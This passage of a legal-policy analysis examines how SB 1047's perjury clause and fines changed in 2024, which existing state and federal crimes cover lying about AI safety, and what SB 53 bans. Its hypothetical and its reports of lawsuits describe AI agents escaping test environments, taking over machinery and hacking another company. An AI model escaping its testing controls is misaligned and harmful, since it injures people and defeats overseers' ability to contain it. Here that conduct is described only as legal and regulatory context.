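But the August amendments also undercut the second of Wiener's reasons by limiting developers' civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company that lied in its statement of compliance would have faced no fine under SB 1047 itself if the lie caused neither. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to stop the lying, but that would have done little to punish the company for having lied. An auditor who knowingly repeated the same false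 statement could have been fined even without harm or an imminent threat.

| | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer signed | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, unsworn |
| Who received it | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general |
| Prison for a knowing lie | Up to four years, for perjury | Nothing in the bill; existing law on false filings |
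| Civil penalty for the company if nobody was hurt | Yes | Only if there was an imminent threat |
| Auditor who knowingly misstated a material fact | No specific penalty | Civil penalty |

### Who asked for the change

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for the removal three weeks before it happened. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of amendments. One was to remove "mentions of criminal penalties or legal terms like 'perjury'", which the company considered inessential to the bill's main aims. This was the third of nine items listed as minor changes. Anthropic devoted far more of the letter to its main demand, that the state should mostly wait for harm before penalising anyone.

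In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz also urged Wiener to "seriously reconsider" this clause, but it did not propose alternative wording. Wiener had complained in July that neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Y Combinator, which had made the clause notorious, had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

Wiener gave Anthropic some of the credit for the amendments as a whole. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes him as having accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not everything it wanted. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* listed the end of the perjury threat among the changes made with Anthropic's input. Anthropic therefore clearly requested this change and got it, but it is less clear that the request was decisive. Wiener's office attributed the change to misrepresentation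 by opponents, which points more towards Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz.

The amended bill was in one respect softer on lying than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic wanted to replace the criminal penalty for lying with civil enforcement, which the state could use before any harm occurred if a developer failed to publish or follow its safety framework or made materially false statements about it. The August amendments removed the criminal penalty and also delayed most civil penalties until there was harm or an imminent threat.

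Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks. It praised the requirement that companies be honest with the public about their safety frameworks and test results, and did not mention perjury.

### Whether the removal mattered

Brookings thought the change "might not make much difference" because perjury convictions are so rare. It saw the phrase "under penalty of perjury" mostly as a reminder to tell the truth. But it added that an intentional lie about a safety framework might deserve criminal punishment, given how serious the possible harms were.

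The rarity of perjury convictions also weakens the case of the clause's opponents, because it means few honest officers had reason to fear prison. It is hard to argue both that the clause would have terrified California's AI industry and that removing it did not reduce deterrence.

The threat of prosecution can change behavior even when convictions are rare. SB 1047's perjury penalty would have applied to a few senior officers with good lawyers and a lot to lose, and such people tend to check what they sign. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 threatened chief executives with prison for knowingly certifying false financial reports. Prosecutors brought few cases under that provision, but many companies began asking lower-ranking managers to sign off on their own figures first. A chief technology officer at risk of a perjury charge might similarly have asked her safety team to confirm in writing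 that each test had taken place. The August text still required a senior officer to sign, so some of this pressure remained, but she had less reason to be careful.

Brookings was probably right about the clause taken alone. An officer who knowingly sent the attorney general a false statement would still have risked prosecution under existing law. The limit on civil penalties mattered more, because it removed the easier way of punishing a lie when the harsher way was also being removed.

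The concession also won little visible support. The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 32 to 1, but it accepted the Assembly's amendments, including this one, by only 30 to 9. The governor then vetoed the bill, which no longer contained any criminal penalty.

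## Existing crimes that cover lying about AI safety

Lying to California about AI safety remained illegal after legislators removed the perjury clause from SB 1047. Under section 115 of the California Penal Code, knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a felony that can lead to prison. Brookings overlooked this when it wrote that the state's standard civil liability for lying in government documents had replaced the clause. Calvin was probably thinking of section 115 when he wrote that existing law would apply to SB 1047's unsworn statements of compliance. Several federal crimes can also cover lies about AI safety, depending on who is lied to and whether the liar is seeking money.

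### False documents given to a state office

Section 115, which appears in Santa Clara County's *California Penal Code Section 115*, applies to a person who "knowingly procures or offers" a false or forged instrument for filing in a public office. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *Procuring Filing of False Document or Offering False Document for Filing* (2025), requires the prosecutor to prove that:

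1. the defendant offered a false document for filing in a California public office, or caused someone to file it;
2. she knew that it was false;
3. it was a document that someone could legally file if it were genuine.

The law firm Shouse Law gives the maximum sentence as three years, which is one year less than for perjury. Each false document is a separate offence with its own punishment, so an officer who filed a false report every quarter for two years could face eight counts.

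In some ways section 115 is broader than perjury. The document does not have to be sworn or signed, and a person who causes someone else to file it is guilty if she knows it is false. A team leader who faked a test result so that it would go into a report to the state could therefore be guilty, even if the executive who sent the report believed it. In a perjury case, one witness is not enough to prove a statement false, but that rule does not apply to section 115.

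It is less clear which documents count as an "instrument". California courts have included bail bonds, a restraining order and referrals for probation work, but they have been reluctant to include everything a person might file with the government. In *People v. Powers* (2004), which concerned false fishing records, the court adopted a two-part test. First, the false information must be material. Second, either the law must require or allow the government to act in reliance on it, or the filing must affect other people's significant rights or duties as the underlying law intended. An AI developer's safety reports resemble fishing records fairly closely, since a business must make both so that the state can manage a risk it cannot easily observe. But no court seems to have decided whether section 115 covers them.

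New York has two degrees of the equivalent offence. A person commits the lesser one by giving a public office a written document she knows contains false information, expecting it to become part of the office's records (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 175.30*). The maximum sentence is 364 days in jail. The more serious degree also requires intent to defraud the state (Justia, *Offering a False Instrument for Filing in the First Degree*, 2023) and carries up to four years in prison, according to The Blanch Law Firm.

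A person can defraud the state without taking its money. In *People v. Kase* (1981), New York's highest court upheld a conviction over false papers that a lawyer had sent to the State Liquor Authority, reasoning that obstructing a regulator's work was enough. New York's definition of a written instrument also includes computer data, so a report that a company uploaded through a website would probably count.

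### Federal offences

The main federal offence is making false statements, under 18 U.S.C. 1001. A person commits it if she knowingly and wilfully tells a material lie in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, or uses a trick or scheme to hide a material fact that she has a duty to disclose. The lie does not have to be under oath, and can be made in an email or a meeting. It is material if it could influence the agency's decision, even if it did not. Since 2014 the Department of Justice has accepted that "wilfully" here means the speaker knew that lying was unlawful. The maximum sentence is usually five years.

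Wire fraud, under 18 U.S.C. 1343, carries up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that someone planned to obtain money or property through a material lie and used an interstate electronic communication to do it. Almost any email satisfies the last requirement, but the property requirement makes the offence much narrower. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that lying to Louisiana to get a video poker licence was not mail fraud, because a licence is not the state's property before the state issues it. The mail fraud statute has nearly the same wording as the wire fraud statute, so a developer that lied to a regulator to avoid restrictions on a model could make the same argument.

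The Court interpreted wire fraud more broadly in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which concerned a contractor who lied to win painting work on public projects in Philadelphia. It held that winning a contract through a material lie can be wire fraud even if the liar did not intend the customer to lose money. A developer that won a government contract by claiming to have run safety tests that it never ran could therefore be guilty even if its model worked perfectly.

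Securities fraud usually means a violation of section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the related Rule 10b-5, which forbid materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. These rules also protect people who invest in private companies. A second offence, 18 U.S.C. 1348, covers fraud involving the securities of companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and carries up to 25 years.

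The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, also applies. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519, a person who falsifies, hides or destroys a record to obstruct or influence a federal matter faces up to 20 years in prison, even if no investigation has started. New York also makes it a crime to falsify business records. *New York State Law*, the penal code list on the Yonkers police site, classes the offence as a felony in the first degree and a misdemeanor in the second.

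The other Sarbanes-Oxley offence, 18 U.S.C. 1350, applies to the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that reports to the SEC. They must certify that each annual and quarterly report presents the company's finances fairly. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years for knowingly signing a false certificate and 20 for doing so wilfully. A lie about safety would be covered only if it made the report misrepresent the company's finances, for example by hiding a large expected payment to victims of an accident.

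| Offence | Who receives the lie | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a false instrument (California) | A California public office | Knew the document was false | 3 years |
| Offering a false instrument, second degree (New York) | A New York public office | Knew it contained false information | 364 days |
| Offering a false instrument, first degree (New York) | A New York public office | Same, plus intent to defraud the state | 4 years |
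| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | The federal government | Knowing and wilful | 5 years |
| Wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Usually someone with money or property to lose | Intent to defraud | 20 years |
| Securities fraud, section 10(b) | People who buy or sell securities | Wilful | 20 years |
| Securities fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1348 | Investors in a company that reports to the SEC | Knowing, with intent to defraud | 25 years |
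| Falsifying records, 18 U.S.C. 1519 | Nobody has to receive it | Intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter | 20 years |
| False certification of accounts, 18 U.S.C. 1350 | The SEC | Knowing, or wilful for the higher maximum | 10 or 20 years |

### Prosecutions for false claims about AI

Federal prosecutors have charged several founders and executives who made false claims about AI. The alleged victims were investors who lost money, and none of the cases concerned the safety of a model.

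In April 2025, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had told investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help except in unusual cases. According to the indictment, the true automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Nate raised more than $40 million before it ran out of money.

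The same office had charged Ilit Raz with the same two offences in June 2024. Raz founded Joonko, a recruitment start-up that claimed to use AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups. Prosecutors alleged that she raised at least $21 million by exaggerating Joonko's revenue and number of customers, and that she supported these claims with forged contracts and bank statements. Most of the alleged lies were about sales rather than technology. Neither founder appears to have been convicted by the end of 2025.

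Paul Roberts ran Kubient, an advertising company that sold an AI tool for detecting fraudulent clicks. Kubient reported about $1.3 million in revenue for testing the tool on a customer's data, but it never ran the tests, and Roberts had employees create fake reports to show the auditors. Kubient used the invented results to promote the tool when it sold shares to the public. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and in March 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. An AI developer that invented safety test results before selling shares would be doing something fairly similar.

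The Theranos prosecutions show how a case involving a risk to health can depend on money. The company sold unreliable blood tests. In January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A different jury later convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients. Patients could count as victims because they had paid for the tests. The offence would not have applied so easily to someone who was harmed by a faulty test but had paid nothing.

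### One accident and four lies

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco cancels the night shift that watches its AI agents during tests. One night an agent escapes its test environment and takes control of machinery in a warehouse, where a worker is injured. Nobody at the company notices for nine hours. Two other agents had escaped earlier that year without hurting anyone. The executives know all this, and the company lies about it in four places.

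The company claims in the safety framework on its website that staff watch every test live, but its head of safety knows that they do not. She has not filed anything with a state office or told the federal government anything, so section 115 and the federal false-statement offence do not apply. Wire fraud might apply if the company used the claim to get money, for example by sending the framework to a bank that had asked about monitoring before buying a subscription.

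Otherwise the most relevant crime is a misdemeanor under section 17500 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits making untrue or misleading statements to the public in order to sell goods or services. The maximum sentence is six months in jail, and a speaker can be convicted if they should have known the statement was untrue. The company could argue that a safety framework is not an advertisement, but in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) the California Supreme Court allowed a civil suit over Nike's public defence of its suppliers' working conditions, because such statements could be commercial speech. A developer that tells customers to read its framework would be in a similar position. The company would also risk a civil penalty under SB 53's false-statement provision.

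Section 115 probably applies if the company falsely tells California's Office of Emergency Services, in an incident report, that staff stopped the agent within ten minutes. The length of the escape is material, and the office receives these reports so that the state can respond to them. In New York, an equivalent false report would be at least a misdemeanor. Wire fraud is a poor fit because the company is not trying to take anything that belongs to the state.

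Section 115 punishes false documents but not missing ones, so the company would be safer from prosecution if it sent no report, though it would still risk a civil penalty for failing to report. An executive choosing between lying and not reporting would therefore have a reason not to report, which would leave the state with even less information.

**An answer to a federal agency.** An agency asks whether any AI agent has escaped before, and the head of safety emails back that none has. This is the easiest of the four lies to prosecute because the question was specific and she knew her answer was false. She could face up to five years in prison for making a false statement, and up to 20 years if she also edits the test logs to match her answer. Declining to answer a voluntary request would not have been a crime.

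If two or more people agree to mislead the agency, prosecutors can also charge them with conspiracy to defraud the United States, under 18 U.S.C. 371, which carries up to five years in prison. Unlike wire fraud, this offence does not require anyone to lose property. The Department of Justice used it against Boeing in 2021, alleging that two Boeing pilots had deceived the federal aviation regulator about 737 MAX flight-control software involved in crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request. Prosecutors also charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with wire fraud against airlines, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

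**A share prospectus.** The company goes public after an agent has escaped from testing, and its prospectus states that its agents could one day escape. The statement is true, but investors would reasonably conclude that no agent had escaped yet. In a civil case against Google's parent company, *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for California held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors when the event has already happened. If the executives worded the warning this way to hide the accident, they could face up to 20 years in prison for securities fraud. Wilfully putting an untrue statement in a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, is a separate offence that carries up to five years.

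The company would probably argue that one warehouse injury was too small to matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A prosecutor could answer that three escapes in a year might lead the government to restrict the company's products. The false-certification offence would not cover the prospectus, because it applies only to later annual and quarterly reports.

### Gaps in the existing offences

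The largest gap is for lies on a company's website. Fraud offences protect people's money and property, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have bought anything from its developer. The offences that protect the government's work require a filing or a federal matter, and a lie on a website can deceive journalists, researchers and the public without involving either.

Vague promises are another problem, because a prosecutor has to show that a particular statement was false. Judges often treat phrases such as "we take safety extremely seriously" as too general to be material. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a federal appeals court held that Hewlett-Packard had not deceived investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it, since the code mostly described what the company hoped its staff would do. Courts might treat a safety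 framework full of words such as "aim" and "strive" the same way, but they would not do so with a specific claim such as "An outside laboratory tests every model before release."

Sincere opinions are also difficult to punish. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a civil case about a registration statement, that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. An executive who believes her model is safe can say so, but her statement may be misleading if she hides that her own testers disagreed. This matters in AI safety because experts disagree widely about how dangerous models are, and an executive can usually find one who shares her view.

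Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Durland v. United States* (1896), a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never intends to keep it, but changing one's mind later is not fraud. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to that. Even if the report is right, prosecutors would also need evidence that OpenAI never intended to provide the computing power and that it made the promise to get somebody's money.

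A company that drops a commitment but keeps it on its website and refers new investors to it is making a false statement about its current practice.

### Investigations of frontier developers

No criminal investigation of a frontier developer over its safety statements appears to have become public by December 2026. Grand juries work in secret, so an undisclosed investigation could exist.

Two criminal investigations concern what AI systems did. In November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office was investigating OpenAI and other companies, which she did not name, over the apparent infiltration of banks by AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). Florida's attorney general began a criminal inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Free Press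 Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI denies that its products were connected to the shooting.

Claims of deception have instead appeared in civil cases. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The state accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. Those suits are mainly about harm to children and other vulnerable users, but they depend on the idea that falsely claiming a product is safe is a deceptive way to sell it.

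California's suit against OpenAI is closer to what frontier AI laws cover. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October and sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

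The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News coverage. Even if true, this does not clearly fit any of the offences above, because OpenAI would have told the government about the incidents, and staying silent in public is not filing a false document. The omission could matter more to investors, since OpenAI is preparing to list its shares and its prospectus will have to describe its business risks.

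Other civil investigations could also lead to criminal cases. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware's Department of Justice had subpoenaed OpenAI, a year after approving its conversion to a for-profit structure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An unnamed source said the agency planned to question the companies' top executives.

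An executive who lied to the FTC could go to prison even if the agency found nothing wrong with the company's original claims. In a similar case, the businesswoman Martha Stewart sold shares in a drug company in 2001 just before bad news about it became public. Prosecutors never charged her with insider trading, but in 2004 a jury convicted her of lying to the investigators who asked about the sale, and she served five months in prison.

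## SB 1047's fines and the move to enforcement after harm

SB 1047 would have put pressure on developers mainly through civil cases, since its perjury clause covered only what officers signed. In June 2024 the bill let the attorney general seek fines from a company that had broken the rules but hurt nobody. By the end of August the bill no longer allowed this for most violations. Between those dates, Anthropic and the bill's supporters disagreed about whether the government should punish unsafe AI development before an accident or only after one.

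### Remedies in the June text

Under the California Legislature's 5 June text, a court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. The court would base this cost on average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so a company that owned its chips could not argue that training had cost it very little.

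Because of the bill's $100 million cost threshold, the maximum fine was never much below $10 million for a first violation or $30 million for a later one. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

Earlier versions had applied the same percentages to all non-labour costs of developing the model, probably including data and failed experiments. The June amendments narrowed this to the cost of computing power, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was still describing the broader formula two weeks later.

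The maximum fine did not depend on how serious the violation was, so a company that submitted its safety framework a week late faced the same limit as one that released a model it knew to be dangerous. A judge would have had to choose a sensible amount below that limit. The bill also did not specify whether two breaches involving the same model counted as a first violation and a later one.

Besides fines, the attorney general could seek damages for people who had suffered a loss, including punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the company. The court could also issue an injunction, order the company to delete the model and its weights, or order a full shutdown. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to unreasonably avoid liability, the court could make the related companies pay as well.

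A court could grant an injunction or order deletion only in response to death, bodily harm, damage to property, theft, or an imminent risk to public safety. The bill's paragraphs on fines and on damages and shutdown orders did not include this condition.

The committee read the harm requirement broadly, as also covering damages and shutdown orders. This made little difference to damages, but for shutdown orders the narrower reading fits the text better. The bill barred courts from shutting down a model that posed no imminent threat if the violation happened before 2026. That rule would have been unnecessary if courts could never shut down such a model.

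The bill also delayed the penalties. Fines and deletion orders applied only to violations from January 2026, and damages to violations from July 2025.

If a company skipped the biology tests that its own framework required, the state could fine it, but could get an injunction making it run them only if someone had been hurt or was about to be.

### Wiener's statement of 1 July

In the letter that rebutted the claim about jailing developers, Wiener (2024) wrote that the attorney general could sue under the bill "if and only if" a developer failed to test its model or to reduce catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

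This was wrong about the 5 June text, which let the state seek a fine even if no harm had occurred. An injunction did require an injury, property damage or an imminent threat, but none of these had to amount to a catastrophe.

By 1 July the current version of the bill was the one dated 20 June in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, but the statement was almost certainly wrong about that version too. The committee's summary of the amendments that produced it listed the fine separately from the remedies that required harm. The committee also recorded Wiener's promise to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on restructuring enforcement later. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, a day after Wiener's letter. Three weeks later Anthropic (2024) was still objecting that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred".

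Wiener may have been thinking of damages. He compared the bill with tort law, under which people can sue those who carelessly injure them, and argued that SB 1047 was much narrower because only the attorney general could enforce it. (According to the legislation tracker Plural, another version from that summer also let the state Labor Commissioner sue.) The comparison was reasonable for damages, but the fines went further than existing law because nobody can win an ordinary negligence case without an injury. Wiener's letter, which was meant to correct other people's inaccuracies, did not mention the fines.

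### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic's letter of 23 July proposed changes that would have made Wiener's description nearly true. The company asked legislators to replace most enforcement before harm occurs with what it called deterrence, meaning the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes that actually happened.

Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, less than a year earlier. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require measures that were burdensome, useless or both, and that detailed rules might lock the whole industry into poor practices.

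The company had other reasons too. It thought that an agency with a vague mandate might follow a political agenda, and that developers could respond to new evidence faster than regulators could rewrite rules. It also thought deterrence might even appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could choose not to prepare for one, at their own risk.

Anthropic's proposal would have required any company that spent more than $100 million training a model to publish a safety framework, but the state would not have controlled its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could have acted only if a company failed to publish or follow its framework, if it made a materially false statement about the framework, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

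After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the company's framework when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. If the framework fell short of best practice and the defect had contributed to the disaster, the company could be liable even if a terrorist was also to blame. Anthropic said nobody would hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for an attack planned on one of its machines, but argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse to help.

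This was a real concession from a company that would have been subject to the law, because it accepted that developers should share responsibility for what their customers do. But a company could publish a weak framework, follow it exactly and face no penalty until a disaster was imminent or had already happened.

Anthropic's description of the bill as prescriptive was only partly fair. The 5 June text had required developers of non-exempt models to implement all relevant official guidance and industry best practices, including guidance that did not yet exist. The privacy committee's amendments reduced this to a duty to consider guidance. Developers still wrote their own frameworks, but each framework had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and the state could go to court if it thought a framework failed to do so.

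### The August amendments

The California Legislature's final text kept the 10 and 30 per cent limits but applied them only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be catastrophic. A violation that led to a model wiping a small firm's customer records would probably have been enough. But the violation itself had to cause the harm, so a company that had skipped a test could argue that the test would not have caught the problem.

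For injunctions, by contrast, legislators removed the requirement for harm. They also removed the explicit references to deletion and shutdown orders, although a court could still grant any relief it considered appropriate. Anthropic had asked them to replace deletion with "full securing", which would have left a few copies of the weights under heavy protection, but the final text did not include that either.

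| Remedy against a developer | 5 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of up to 10 or 30 per cent of training compute | No harm needed | Harm or imminent threat needed |
| Injunction | Harm or imminent risk needed | No harm needed |
| Deletion of the model | Harm or imminent risk needed | Not mentioned |
| Full shutdown | No harm needed, though the committee thought otherwise | Not mentioned |
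| Damages | Available for people with a loss | Available for people with a loss |

The attorney general could therefore have asked a judge to make the company run the biology tests it had skipped, but could not have fined it unless skipping them had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

A few fines still did not depend on harm. They applied to companies that retaliated against whistleblowers, to auditors who broke the audit rules, and to operators of large computing clusters who failed to check their customers.

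The Los Angeles Times noted that developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of providing reasonable assurance. Courts would judge this partly by the quality of the company's framework, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how thoroughly the company had investigated the risks. Anthropic's letter had requested something close to this, but the June text had already required the Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions based on very similar factors.

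### Anthropic's second letter

In an August letter to Newsom signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The company was cautiously favourable but not certain that the benefits outweighed the costs.

Anthropic worried about two ways the bill could still be enforced before any harm occurred. It called the attorney general's power to enforce the whole bill through injunctions "a vector for overreach". It was also concerned about audits, because a state agency could set binding rules for auditors, who had to check compliance with every requirement in the bill, including the duty of reasonable care. Companies did not have to adopt auditors' recommendations, but Anthropic thought the state might still end up deciding indirectly what a good framework looked like.

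Anthropic also admitted in the letter that if the law only required companies to publish their plans, they could publish very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It suggested addressing this with stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules. It also accepted that detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two or three years.

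### Replies to Anthropic

Some AI safety advocates replied that Anthropic's July proposal would remove the bill's main means of preventing a disaster. A fine for a bad testing plan can make a company improve the plan before anyone dies in an attack with an engineered virus, whereas a lawsuit over the attack would come after the deaths. The privacy committee had already quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

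Anthropic's plan would have let the state act before harm occurred if a catastrophic risk was imminent. That exception would help only if the state learned of the danger in time, and the plan included no specialist agency to look for it.

Critics also pointed out that someone would eventually have to judge the framework. If a state agency lacks the expertise to judge it before a disaster, a jury will probably do no better afterwards, and jurors who know the disaster happened may struggle to see how the risk looked beforehand. Anthropic could reasonably reply that a trial would at least have evidence of what went wrong, and that the industry might have settled on better practices by then.

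Anthropic warned in its August letter that serious misuse could arrive in one to three years, but thought detailed rules might be appropriate in two or three. A new agency needs time to hire staff and write guidance, so a state that waited for the science to settle might not be ready when the misuse began. The June text already gave companies some time to learn, since violations before 2026 could not lead to fines.

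### Shavell's comparison

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Under regulation, the state sets requirements and enforces them whether or not anyone has been hurt. Shavell argued that the better choice depends on whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

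Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than the regulator does, because a poorly informed regulator will demand too much of some companies and too little of others. This supports Anthropic's position, since in 2024 the developers employed most of the people who understood frontier models. But Shavell also recognised that a regulator may know more when understanding a danger takes research that individual companies have little reason to fund. Some AI risks are like this, since a government can use classified information about biological weapons and compare test results from companies that would not share them with each other.

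Anthropic's own experience also weakens the knowledge argument slightly, because leaving the choice of precautions to developers has less value if they do not know which ones work, although they are still likely to learn faster than the state. The argument is strongest against rules about what a framework must contain. It hardly applies to fines for hiding test results, because the state only has to find out whether the company told the truth. Anthropic wanted the state to keep the power to punish lies of this kind before any harm occurs.

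Companies' limited ability to pay supports the critics. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cause $100 billion of harm. The precaution is worth the money because it prevents $100 million of harm on average. But a company with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss from the accident is only $10 million. If it cared only about money, it would not take the precaution.

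A fine for skipping the precaution does not have this problem. It only has to exceed the cost of the precaution, after allowing for the chance that the violation goes unnoticed, and a company can usually afford that. Developers do have other reasons to avoid catastrophes, including their reputations and consciences, and a rich enough company could pay for many accidents that would bankrupt a smaller one. But the bill was meant to address disasters with mass casualties, and no one could sue after human extinction, which the privacy committee mentioned.

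Insurance can reduce the problem by giving insurers a reason to check a company's precautions, but SB 1047 did not require developers to buy any. Its rule on subsidiaries stopped companies from hiding assets but did not help if they lacked the money to pay.

Shavell noted that liability also works badly when victims cannot tell who harmed them, or when the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to bother suing. The second problem would be small here, because the attorney general could sue on everyone's behalf and a catastrophe would attract a huge investigation. The first is more serious, because an attacker might use several models, or run a stolen copy on private machines, and leave little evidence of which company's safeguards had failed. SB 1047 partly addressed this by requiring developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Anthropic's proposal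 to make developers share liability with the attacker would also have made it harder for developers to escape being sued.

Shavell thought that liability usually costs the state less than regulation, because the state spends nothing on cases until somebody is hurt. Only a handful of companies could afford to train a model covered by SB 1047, so the state would have few to oversee and this saving matters less than usual.

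Shavell concluded that liability and safety regulation often work best together, and his comparison partly supports each side. Anthropic had the better argument about detailed rules for safety frameworks in 2024 and about accidents small enough for a company to pay for, while its critics had the better argument about the largest disasters. Much therefore depends on whether companies will have smaller accidents first and learn from them to be careful, and nobody could be sure of that.

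The final bill still combined the two systems, since it kept injunctions, audits and damages. But Shavell's reasoning suggests that legislators tied the fines to the wrong cases. After harm occurs, damages already make the company pay, and a fine limited to a fraction of its computing costs adds little. If a model that cost $200 million to train caused $1 billion of harm, the fine for a first violation could add at most $20 million, or 2 per cent. Fines are most useful when there are no victims to compensate, and the August amendments stopped the state from using them in most of those cases.

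An injunction can make a company run a required test it skipped, but the company loses little by waiting until the state finds out. The threat of a fine gives it a reason to run the test without an order.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection, according to Foley & Lardner, was to which models it covered. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

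In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the size of the fines, the new requirement for harm, or injunctions, so nothing in it suggests that the amended enforcement rules influenced his decision. On timing, he sounded closer to Anthropic's critics than to Anthropic, agreeing with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but did not say what those consequences should be or whether the state should be able to impose them before anyone was hurt.

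## California's SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers much of the dishonesty that SB 1047's perjury clause targeted, but it imposes civil penalties on companies.

### The false-statement provision

The text from the California Legislature contains two bans on "materially false or misleading" statements:

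- No frontier developer may make such a statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make one about whether it has implemented or complied with its own safety framework.

Both bans exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so good faith alone does not exempt a statement.

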